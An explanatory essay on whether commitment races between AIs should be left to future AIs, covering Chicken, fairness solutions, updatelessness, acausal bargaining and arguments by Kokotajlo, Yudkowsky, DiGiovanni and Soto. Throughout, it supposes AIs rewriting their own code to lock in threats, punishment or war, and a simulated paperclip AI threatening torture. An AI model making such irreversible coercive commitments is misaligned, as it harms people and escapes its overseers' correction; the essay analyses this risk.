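# Should commitment races be left to future AIs to solve?

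## What is a commitment race, and why leave it to future AIs?

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns how the others have bound themselves, at the risk that the commitments clash. A commitment here is any step that binds an agent's later behaviour. People commit themselves through contracts and oaths, and an AI might do so by changing its own code, its values or its decision rule. Game theorists have known for decades that a bargainer can gain by restricting its own options, but this becomes a problem when several bargainers try it at once.

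Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, set out the general problem and applied it to advanced AI. Drawing on discussions that went back a decade, he tentatively suggested that building AIs able to modify themselves might set off such a race. He didn't think disaster was the default outcome, but he thought the stakes were high enough to deserve far more thought than anyone had given them. In a note added in September 2020, he ranked the problem among the most important things to think about. Much of the argument since then has been over whether people should work on the problem now or leave it to future AIs.

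### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", a word he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers do. He means agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the present options and threats came about. Suppose a stranger threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays. Many owners would care that the demand is extortion, and some would refuse for that reason alone. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense pays if the price is lower than the expected damage.

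Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, whether or not those others behaved decently in doing so. He also calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. The same decision rule produces both traits, the first when the agent is threatened and the second when it can threaten others.

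Reputation normally keeps this in check. Even a consequentialist pupil may refuse to hand over his lunch money, because if he gives in today he can expect the same demand tomorrow. The check weakens when a single encounter matters more than everything after it, or when nobody who matters later will hear of it. Repeated encounters do not guarantee safety either. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that a very wide range of arrangements can be stable if the players expect punishment for departing from them. If both players start out believing that one of them will respond to any departure from his favourite arrangement with permanent punishment, he gets that arrangement.

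Among agents like these, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. The usual illustration is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or "dare", that is, drive on. With some simple payoffs (the row driver's payoff comes first in each cell) the game looks like this:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
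| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a driver sees the other driver throw her steering wheel out of the window, he can only swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0. He therefore swerves, and she gets 4.

Suppose both drivers must decide without seeing what the other has done. Let *p* be the probability a driver assigns to the other swerving. Daring has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and swerving has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Daring is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/2. Two drivers who each put *p* at 0.6 expect 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from swerving, so both dare, crash, and get nothing. Each knowingly accepted a 40 per cent chance of a crash for an expected gain of 0.2.

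Accurate beliefs alone do not remove the danger. The drivers were mistaken, since each thought the other would probably swerve when the other was certain not to. But the game also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves exactly half the time and knows the other does too. They still crash in one game out of four, and each averages 2, when each could have had 3 if both had swerved.

Making the crash worse deters only some drivers. If a crash leaves each driver at −8 instead of 0, daring is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.9. A driver who is confident enough will still dare, and so will one who minds the crash less than most. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) makes the general point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, using a distinction from economics. Conflict is always wasteful *ex post*, once the outcome is known, because some deal would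 have left both sides better off. But risking conflict can still be the best strategy *ex ante*, given what an agent knows when it chooses. Very capable agents could therefore fight without either making an error in reasoning.

### What "first" means

For Kokotajlo, an agent commits "first" if it binds itself before it learns what another agent has committed to. He warns against reading "first" as earlier by the clock, which is what it seems to mean in the version with the steering wheel. Each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline and makes choices as it goes. A consequentialist gives way to the commitments it already knows about, but it can still hope to shape the behaviour of agents who will learn about it later.

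An AI built a century after its rival could thus be "first" if it fixed its demands before studying the rival, and the rival then worked out what those demands would be. Knowledge can even be a handicap. An ignorant agent that commits to "my terms or war" may do well against a better-informed one that understands the threat is real and would rather accept the terms than fight. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid learning what the other side has demanded until it has settled its own demand, much as a driver in Chicken might put on a blindfold. If both drivers do so, they are back in the game in which neither can see the other.

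### Two ideas of fairness

A commitment race can end in war even if neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then change themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

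The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable answers to a bargaining problem, in which all parties prefer some agreement to conflict but disagree about which agreement. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The two solutions coincide in many simple cases, but differ when the parties' best possible outcomes are unequal.

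Suppose two AIs must divide ten units of a resource, and neither gets anything without a deal. Each values every unit it can use equally, but the second can use at most five. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two AIs' gains, so it is (5, 5) with or without that limit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get. Because of the limit, those maximums are 10 and 5, so the first AI gets twice as much as the second. The result is about (6.67, 3.33), which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

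If each AI has adopted the solution that favours it, the first demands 6.67 units and the second demands 5, for a total of 11.67 when only ten are available. The second AI considers the demand for 6.67 bullying because it exceeds the first AI's Nash share of 5, while the first considers the demand for 5 bullying because it exceeds the second AI's Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 3.33. Each has committed to punishing the demand that the other has committed to making, so a disagreement over 1.67 units can lose them all ten, or more if the punishment extends beyond the disputed resource.

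If each AI had adopted the other's standard, their demands would have totaled 8.33, with something left over. The AIs could not have known from either standard alone which of these situations they were in.

### Commitments made all at once

Kokotajlo thought the danger was greatest when two further ideas are combined, one of which is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Suppose a rival has committed to fight unless it gets nine out of ten units. An ordinary consequentialist that learns this takes the remaining unit. An updateless agent considers which policy towards such demands would have looked best before it heard this one. If a policy of refusal would have deterred enough of them, it refuses, even though it now loses the last unit.

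Becoming updateless is therefore like making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo sees a strong incentive for consequentialists to do it as early as they can. An updateless agent acts on the beliefs it held when it became updateless. If those beliefs already included a rival's threat, giving in may be the best policy given those beliefs, so an agent can lose bargaining power by waiting. But if it hurries, it may fix its policy while its ideas are still poor. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so each must decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it commits.

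Updatelessness also doesn't remove the clash when both agents are updateless. As DiGiovanni points out, if each refuses to let the other's demand influence its own, they are in the same position as the drivers who cannot see each other. The more each expected the other to swerve, the more reason it has to dare, and nothing ensures that they started with the same expectations.

The other idea is acausal bargaining, in which agents that cannot communicate bargain by reasoning about or simulating each other. Two AIs in distant parts of the universe might each work out what the other would demand and adjust their behaviour to it. Kokotajlo worries that other agents can, in effect, observe the thoughts of an agent in this position, so it cannot bluff. If it keeps thinking, it may also discover another agent's commitment and give in to it.

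The April 2025 LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence) illustrates this with a story. A civilisation in 2050 simulates possible histories and comes across an AI that wants only paperclips. The simulated AI warns its observers that copies of it exist elsewhere, and that one of them will some day simulate the observers in return and torture them if they are making too few paperclips. The civilisation is vulnerable to this threat because it ran the simulation before binding itself to ignore such threats. If it had bound itself first, the AI would have gained nothing by making one. Whether anything like this could happen is an open question, and Kokotajlo made part of his concern conditional on it. The Chicken and fairness examples apply equally to AIs that meet in the ordinary way.

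### The case for leaving it to the AIs

DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AIs, wrote his 2023 post to counter what he saw as a common tendency on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, to underrate technical work on the subject. A commenter, interstice, replied that most of the problems in the post looked like technical problems in decision theory and bargaining, which AIs should in principle be good at. Future superintelligences would have very strong reasons to solve these problems and would know the strategic situation directly, so it was not clear to interstice that anything people worked out now would be of much use to them.

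This objection is serious because a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, so an AI that cares about outcomes at all has a reason to avoid it, whatever its values are. A researcher today also has to guess who the future parties will be, what they will want, how much damage a fight between them would do and whether they will be able to check each other's promises. These guesses matter, since changing one payoff in Chicken moved the threshold for daring from 0.5 to 0.9. An AI that knows the actual payoffs has a large advantage over a person who has to guess them, even if the AI is no more intelligent.

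In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2019 post, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked what the point of a superintelligent AI would be if people could not let it work out questions like how long an AI should think before it makes commitments. An older exchange had suggested that the race to think as little as possible might be limited because an agent's decision to think less may be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same, in which case it gains no lead. Dai did not like the prospect of people having to rely on such reasoning to settle the question themselves.

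Dai then distinguished two ways of using a better understanding of commitment races. Designers could build it directly into the AI, as a decision theory that handles the races correctly. Or they could study what people do when they try to become less confused about such a problem, and teach an AI to do the same so that it could find the answer itself. Dai favoured the second approach, which he called "metaphilosophical". He had already written about the difficulty that philosophical problems pose for AI earlier that year, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). His position resembles interstice's in leaving the answer to the AI, but it still requires people to teach the AI how to look for that answer.

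The objection combines three premises, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the others.

It assumes that sufficiently capable AIs will find a solution and follow it. Finding one is not enough, because each AI in the ten-unit example had a good solution and they still fought, since their solutions differed. So this assumption has to hold for all, or nearly all, of the AIs that might face each other when the stakes are high.

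It also assumes that they will do this before they commit. An AI that works out the correct theory of bargaining even a day after binding itself to a demand can no longer act on it. Kokotajlo hopes that AIs will be wise enough in time but does not think this is obvious. The 2025 LessWrong post was more confident, arguing that nothing forces an AI to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has spent so much computation on its decision that others can no longer simulate it. On this view, neither deadline is urgent, so each side can take its time to think, commit to roughly a fair share, and only then read the other's commitment. Within four days, its author had found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. The exception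 seems to have no downside, because opponents who don't know about it can't be encouraged by it. But if agents adopt it, blind stubbornness becomes advantageous again, and the race may return.

Finally, the objection assumes that nothing done now would help. This assumption would hardly need a separate defence if AIs were certain to solve the problem in time, but it does if they are only likely to. Early work might raise the odds, and people will decide how the first such AIs are built and trained before those AIs can decide anything. DiGiovanni answered interstice that some of the work can safely wait, but less than the question implied.

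## Would all capable AIs settle on the same fair policy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on decision theory for AI, doubts that smart agents would have commitment races. In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that races only occur between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. In a game of chicken, a driver who always swerves when his opponent throws out her steering wheel gives her a reason to throw it out. If he didn't swerve, she would gain nothing by throwing it out, however early she did it.

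### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum game. In one version, the first player demands *d* of ten units, and the second player accepts or refuses. If the second player accepts, he gets the remaining 10 − *d*. If he refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder thinks 5 is fair. If he accepts a demand of *d* with probability *q*, the demander averages *q* × *d*. The responder can keep that average below 5 by setting *q* just under 5/*d*. For example, he accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than five times in six, so the demander would do better to ask for 5, which the responder always accepts. The fair policy is to demand a fair share and to refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. The table gives the averages when *q* is exactly 5/*d*.

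| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff if he always concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

The rule also limits the damage when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over the difference between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an AI that considers 5 fair would accept a demand for 6.67 about three times in four, so they would lose a quarter of the resource on average instead of all of it. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not at war with an agent that demands 6 and would not look for ways to hurt it in return. He is clearly right about this, because AIs that refuse at random and don't retaliate can survive a good deal of disagreement.

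The rule leaves the responder worse off than conceding against an opponent who does not adapt. If the other player demands 9 whatever happens, the responder refuses about four times in nine and averages 0.56 units, 0.44 less than the 1 unit he would get by conceding. The loss is never large in this game, peaking at about 0.86 units for demands slightly above 7. But in the cases that worry Kokotajlo, a refusal may lead to something much worse than no deal. Suppose it starts a war that leaves each side at −20. The responder can now accept a demand for 9 about 86 per cent of the time and still hold the demander to an average of 5. He refuses far less often, but each refusal is so damaging that he averages about −1.9, which is 2.9 units worse than conceding.

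### Agreeing on the goal

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from an older problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He did not believe that two agents who knew each other to be perfectly rational would be stuck with defection, and he developed a new decision theory to find out what else they could do. He recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets nine units out of ten.

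In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma and bargaining problems differ in kind. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a collective action problem, in which the players agree on the outcome they want but fail to coordinate on it. AIs that can read each other's code have a simple solution: cooperate if and only if the other's program is identical to their own. Better technology makes such solutions easier. In a bargaining problem, the parties want different agreements, and greater ability also helps each party press for the one it prefers. The closest thing to a technical fix he knew of was the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, but he did not consider it a sure solution.

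The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining problem once the players can tie their moves to a shared random device. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. One player could insist on defecting 60 per cent of the time against a partner who always cooperates. The partner would average 1.2, still more than the 1 from mutual defection, and the insisting player would average 4.2. So agents that know how to avoid mutual defection may still have to fight over the terms of cooperation. This removes most of the support that the Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to give Yudkowsky's view, though it doesn't show that capable AIs would bargain badly.

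### Same theory, different decisions

DiGiovanni argues that even if all AIs agreed on what was fair, the fair policy would prevent conflict only if nearly all of them adopted it or their opponents adapted to it.

It is hard to guarantee that nearly all AIs will adopt the same fair policy if they commit before they communicate. Each would have to reason that its own choice determines what the others choose, as it would if they were all running the same program on the same input. DiGiovanni accepts that very capable agents will converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem, but in bargaining the most effective method depends on the other bargainers. An AI that has mostly dealt with agents who give in will learn to press its demands, while one that has mostly dealt with stubborn agents will learn to compromise, and both may be drawing the right lesson from their own experience.

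A shared decision theory would not be enough to make AIs settle on the same policy either. A decision theory ranks options, given beliefs and a description of the situation. Two AIs could follow the same theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the exact calculation is too long. In the Chicken game above, two drivers who both maximise their expected payoff will do opposite things if one thinks their opponent has a 0.6 chance of swerving and the other thinks the chance is 0.4.

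It isn't clear that AIs would share a decision theory. The best-known dispute between decision theories is over Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or the closed box plus a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends taking both, since the choice can no longer change what is in the box. Its rivals recommend taking only the closed box, because players who do so end up with the million.

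A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* (2021) argued that a causal decision theorist that saw it was losing money and rewrote itself would fix only part of the problem. The agent would change how it responds to predictions made after the rewrite, since the rewrite can affect those. It would still take both boxes if the prediction was made earlier, even if the predictor had foreseen the rewrite. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) makes the more general claim that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", citing Cooper and colleagues.

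DiGiovanni also doubts that competition would weed out the worse theories. Causal decision theorists can gain many of the supposed advantages of rival theories by committing in advance, and there is no neutral measure on which taking one box is the better choice. He also cites Bell and colleagues (2021), who showed that, under some assumptions, a common type of reinforcement learning can only settle on policies that take both boxes. Training can change a model's attitudes to decision theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Kimi, a language model, came to favour causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on dilemmas in which a player faces a copy of itself.

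All this counts against the hope that AIs will drift towards one decision theory wherever they start. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, since AIs with different theories can still make deals, and a causal decision theorist can use the identical-program trick as well as anyone. The dependence on training could even help, because AIs trained in similar ways may develop similar attitudes, wise or not. That would help somewhat when AIs built around the same time by similar companies deal with each other, but very little when they must deal with something built elsewhere.

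### Opponents who do not adapt

If not every AI adopts the fair policy, those that do rely on their opponents to notice it and respond sensibly. DiGiovanni asks why opponents should. The fair agent made its policy independent of its opponent's to avoid being exploited, and an opponent can use the same reasoning to commit to a greedy demand.

Such a demand can be worth making even though each refusal turns out to be wasteful. Suppose an agent must demand either 5 or 9 without knowing whom it faces. Some opponents always concede. The rest use the fair policy and accept a demand for 9 half the time, a little less often than 5/9, so demanding 9 earns an average of 4.5 against them. A fair demand earns 5, so demanding 9 does better on average if more than one opponent in nine always concedes. If one in five does, demanding 9 earns an average of 5.4, although four out of ten encounters leave both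 sides with nothing.

Fair agents could respond by always refusing a demand for 9. Demanding 9 would then be worthwhile only if more than five in nine opponents conceded, and a fair agent would lose only the one unit it was offered each time it refused. This is a strong defence if refusal only means no deal, but a much worse gamble if it means war. DiGiovanni does not expect greedy demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he argues that this is well short of nearly certain, because an AI with unusual values may care more about the chance to exploit others than about the risk of conflict.

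Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to avoid fighting. After a refusal, each makes a series of counteroffers, every one worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. They eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than conflict, and neither can gain by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni accepts both claims if everyone takes part. But he imagines a misaligned AI, "Clippy", that is confident an aligned AI, "Friendly", would back down if there were no such procedure. Clippy may refuse to take part, because having a fallback would encourage Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise not to, but Clippy would then need to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than verifying a promise about what Friendly will do. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy's confidence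 would be misplaced, but he notes that this needs a separate argument.

### Two updateless agents

DiGiovanni accepts that updateless agents could avoid one kind of disaster, because they can act on the policy that a wiser version of their past selves would have chosen. If Kokotajlo's AIs fought only because neither had thought of the other's standard of fairness, each could take that standard into account once it learned of it, without losing bargaining power. This would work only if the AIs could convince each other that they are updateless.

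The conflict in Chicken remains even though an updateless driver can decide in advance what to do if she sees that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel. If her policy is to swerve, he gains by throwing it out. To remove that incentive, she must choose an action that doesn't depend on his. When he does the same, they are back in the version of the game where neither can see what the other does.

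Making the commitment conditional doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have arranged for its demand to be withdrawn if the two were incompatible. But if an AI is known to withdraw, others have a reason to demand more from it, so both may prefer to leave that condition out.

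Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes a trade-off in which the more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about others, the better it can respond to them, but the easier it may be to exploit. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a properly updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can still respond as its past self would have wished. Soto agreed about learning but thought the trade-off remained, because the agent must still decide in advance which actions should depend on which facts, and the best choice varies with its starting beliefs. Updateless agents with different starting beliefs may therefore adopt policies that clash.

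Another commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but always let their own reasoning change their behaviour, so that thinking would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that he would happily do this if he were sure everyone else would, but that an agent might think it could gain by exploiting those who did. The proposal therefore depends on the same agreement among AIs as the fair policy.

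### Punishing someone else's fairness

Soto also challenged Yudkowsky directly in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. The fair policy punishes greedy demands so that opponents do better by adopting the agent's idea of fairness, but Soto argued that an opponent can use the same method to impose a different idea.

Suppose Ann thinks that 5 units each is fair, while Bob thinks he deserves 7 and she deserves 3. When Ann asks for 5, Bob accepts slightly less than 60% of the time, so she averages just under 3. She would do better to accept his standard and get 3 every time. Bob is following Yudkowsky's rule exactly, but with a different idea of the fair share. If Ann responds to his demand for 7 in the same way, each is punishing the other for a demand they consider unfair.

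Yudkowsky answered that smart agents would not play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets nine units. They would act so that nobody gained by trying to outdo them in sophistication, and they would not try to outdo anyone else. Against an opponent foolish enough to play that way, he would refuse any offer below nine units. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could behave like this, and that most of them might, but he saw no reason to think it likely. The principle that nobody should profit from greater sophistication is a higher-level idea of fairness, and AIs could disagree about it too. A young superintelligence that believed most others were simulating it and adapting to it would have a reason to be stubborn.

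Soto is right that the arithmetic of refusal does not determine which share is fair. But in a symmetric game, equal division has an advantage over Bob's standard, because two agents can both get 5 if they demand it but cannot both get 7. That gives capable agents some reason to converge on equal division, and it is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's expectation. The advantage shrinks when the parties differ in what they can use or in how much damage they can do. Although the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both treat the parties symmetrically, they gave different answers for Kokotajlo's AIs.

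Soto also disputes the general argument that sufficiently intelligent agents will coordinate. For some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, the difficulty stays fixed while the AI improves, so a sufficiently capable AI will succeed. Beating a copy of itself at Go never gets easier, because the opponent improves as well. Soto thinks that reliably reaching an agreement without waste is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a little more. He allows that the ways to coordinate might improve much faster than the tricks. Intelligence alone is therefore a poor reason to expect AIs to coordinate, though the comparison doesn't show that they will fail.

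### Is there a solution to find?

Wei Dai went further and doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others who tried seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He found it just as plausible that all agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or that they would end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading.

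Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He agreed there was a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had only been describing properties a solution would need, which ruled out some proposals he thought naive. He did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles.

Dai's doubt counts less against future AIs than against Yudkowsky. A few people getting stuck is weak evidence about what a much more capable reasoner could find, and AIs might get along without a general theory, as people mostly do. But nobody has proved that one policy is uniquely rational, and such a proof would have been the best reason to expect all capable AIs to adopt the same one. Without it, the case for convergence rests mainly on the appeal of symmetric divisions and on whatever the AIs have in common.

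## Would AIs be wise enough before they commit?

Even if all capable AIs would eventually agree, it matters how much each of them understands when it commits. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs might lock themselves into a war that anyone could see coming, because AIs in a race have an incentive to commit while they still know little. They also have reasons to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he expects the race to make them commit much sooner than they otherwise would. When they do, they may still be less wise than people in some important respect. Even an AI that is wiser than people could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

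### Stopping too soon

Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either pass, which makes two piles grow, or take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player. Suppose the piles start at 4 and 1 and double with each pass, and the game lasts at most four turns.

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
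|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | 2 | 8 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

On the last turn the second player prefers 32 to 16, so she takes. The first player sees this coming and takes on turn 3, to get 16 instead of 8. She sees that coming too and takes on turn 2, to get 8 instead of 4. So the first player takes on turn 1, and they end up with 4 and 1 when they could have had 64 and 16.

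Passing corresponds to learning more, and taking corresponds to committing. AIs as a group gain if they all learn about the world and each other before they commit, but each gains by committing before the others do. The first player takes at once only because he is sure that the second would take next. If he thought there was more than one chance in seven that she would pass, he would do better to pass and take 16 on his next turn. Likewise, an AI that expects others to keep thinking may be able to think longer before it commits, which might slow the race. But a commitment race is harsher than the centipede game, because two AIs can commit without knowing about each other and both lose everything.

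A commenter on Kokotajlo's post expected AIs to hesitate more than people do, because an agent that truly binds itself gives up flexibility it may need later. Kokotajlo agreed that every agent has to weigh committing early against staying flexible, but thought each would commit earlier than was good for the group. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to it. He thinks doing so would have been disastrous, though he had no clear example when others asked for one.

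He also considered the objection that an AI which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it. The Chicken example gives a reason for doubt. A driver who dares at 60 per cent confidence is maximising his expected payoff, so an AI could make that choice and still be competent at everything else.

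People rarely carry out terrible threats, but there are good reasons not to be reassured by this. Kokotajlo argued that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, while few people could keep a lifelong vow of revenge. Other agents may also find an AI's threats easier to believe, and some AIs harder to retaliate against. An AI may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents who would bully it for showing weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no government restrains them. However, an AI's ability to alter its code also helps it resist threats, since it can rewrite itself to ignore them.

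### Thinking first

Another commenter on the post asked why an AI couldn't simply commit to whatever turned out to be the best game theory. Each of Kokotajlo's two AIs could still punish bullying but make an exception for standards of fairness it had not yet thought of. If it discovered the other AI's standard in time, it would ask for clarification before punishing anyone; otherwise, it could pay compensation and offer to end the retaliation.

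The commenter then realised that the other side might not allow enough time for this. A salesman can say that his offer expires if the customer goes home to think, so she can only rely on decisions she has already worked out. An AI might simulate another for only a hundred steps and never learn that the other would have apologised on the next step. Smaller AIs with limited computing power might also fight over the Earth before any vast intelligence existed. Still, the commenter expected an AI to become extremely intelligent and think very carefully about acausal trade before it simulated anyone, and thought such an AI would probably find the right commitments.

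Kokotajlo called this a plausibly good rule, but not every AI that people build will follow it. He liked the commenter's proposals, which resembled his own, but thought they might have undiscovered flaws. He pointed out that thinking about acausal trade is already, in a sense, engaging in it. An AI that tries to work out how to deal with distant agents may realize what they would demand, which exposes it to the demand.

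Another suggestion was that an updateless agent need not hurry. It can wait until someone threatens it, and then do what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo objected that it is hard to say what this means. The agent's present intelligence includes the knowledge that such threats are common. If it keeps that knowledge when it imagines its earlier choice, it may conclude that it would have committed to giving in. If it sets too much knowledge aside, it may hold itself to a commitment it can now see is foolish. Kokotajlo had heard several proposals for deciding which knowledge to set aside, and recalled that each failed in a different way.

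### Commitments with conditions

An AI could also commit to a procedure instead of a demand. One commenter proposed that when two AIs met, they would first agree on a description of the world and then apply an accepted bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither would have to settle its beliefs about the world in advance. The commenter acknowledged that the AIs would still have to choose which solutions to accept, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over that choice.

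Kokotajlo found the procedure reasonable at first sight. But other commitments had seemed good to him and then turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one safe. The commenter suggested adding a "deliberation module" that could depart from the procedure if the other side gave convincing reasons. Kokotajlo liked this, provided the module reasoned about general principles and natural points of agreement. He thought that if it simply chose the response with the best expected outcome, it would give in to threats and threaten others who were likely to give in, like any other consequentialist.

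Another proposal was to attach exceptions to a commitment, such as "unless I meet an agent with commitment X". The AI wouldn't need to think of X beforehand, as long as agents who cared about X could predict how it would react. Kokotajlo replied that choosing the exceptions takes thought, and that this thinking is itself dangerous. The AI may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten it whatever it does, and give in by making an exception for that agent.

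The commenter answered that no agent which reliably takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem would do this. Kokotajlo offered evidential decision theory as a counterexample. It recommends the option that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. An agent that follows it takes only the closed box but would still make the exception. The commenter then said that updateless decision theories have to solve this problem anyway. That is true but not very reassuring, since neither Dai nor Yudkowsky knows how to solve it.

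### The first AIs

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational, which he expects to handle commitment races well. In his narrow sense of the word, an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair demands at random isn't a consequentialist. He worries about the AIs that people will actually build.

Experts asked to explain rationality today would probably describe causal or evidential decision theory, or choosing the best response to an opponent. All of these are consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and designers might build one into an AI. An AI might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings while still immature, as people do. Or it might become a consequentialist because that works well when it acts alone and in many of its dealings with others. By the time it can change itself into something better, it may already be thinking about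 commitment races and have a reason to make a worse change instead.

This argument is more convincing than the comparison with the centipede game because it doesn't require a wise AI to act unwisely. The AI only has to be able to make lasting commitments before it is wise enough to choose them, which could happen if it can edit its own code or write instructions for its successors early on. Slower progress might help people notice the problem in time. In a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo and the host, Luisa Rodriguez, discussed how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). More years would not remove the race, however, because committing first means committing before rivals, whatever the date.

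### Refusing to look

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that AIs are not short of time, because an AI can refuse to simulate its opponent until it has committed. It gives little weight to thought experiments in which a very simple agent wins by issuing an ultimatum and never yielding. It argues that real agents like that are either too stupid to have any power or were created by smarter beings, in which case the bargaining is really with their creators.

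To show that a clash need not be a disaster, the author imagines two sides dividing a pie. Before looking at the other's commitment, each side commits to taking 51 per cent. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other side holds above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51.

They start with 50 each, and the first penalty reduces both shares to 49. Each side is now two points short of its demand, so it destroys one more point of the other's share, leaving 48. Each side is then three points short, and the shares fall to 47.5, then 47.25, and so on. They settle at 47, the solution to *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*). The two sides lose six points between them because their demands exceeded the total by two.

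The half-point penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70 and lose nothing by it. The agent would get all 70 if the other side demanded only 30, and would still get 49 if the other side demanded 51. If both sides use the full rule, an agent that demands 70 against a demand for 51 gets 28, and its opponent gets 9.

Larger misjudgements destroy more of the pie. If both sides demand *d* per cent and adjust their penalties to match, each keeps 200 − 3*d* per cent of the pie. That is 35 per cent when both demand 55, 20 per cent when both demand 60, and nothing when both demand two thirds. The author expected superintelligences to understand each other's biases well enough to make demands that nearly match, which assumes much of the convergence that DiGiovanni and Soto doubt. Both sides must also have adopted graduated penalties, which may be difficult when the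 penalty is war.

A day after publishing, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. An AI that is thinking about what to demand might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent's threats to influence it. This is close to Kokotajlo's point that thinking about acausal trade is a way of taking part in it. In an earlier exchange about simulations, Kokotajlo also said that refusing to look is a kind of commitment, because the agent binds itself to act on the beliefs it already has, which may be wrong.

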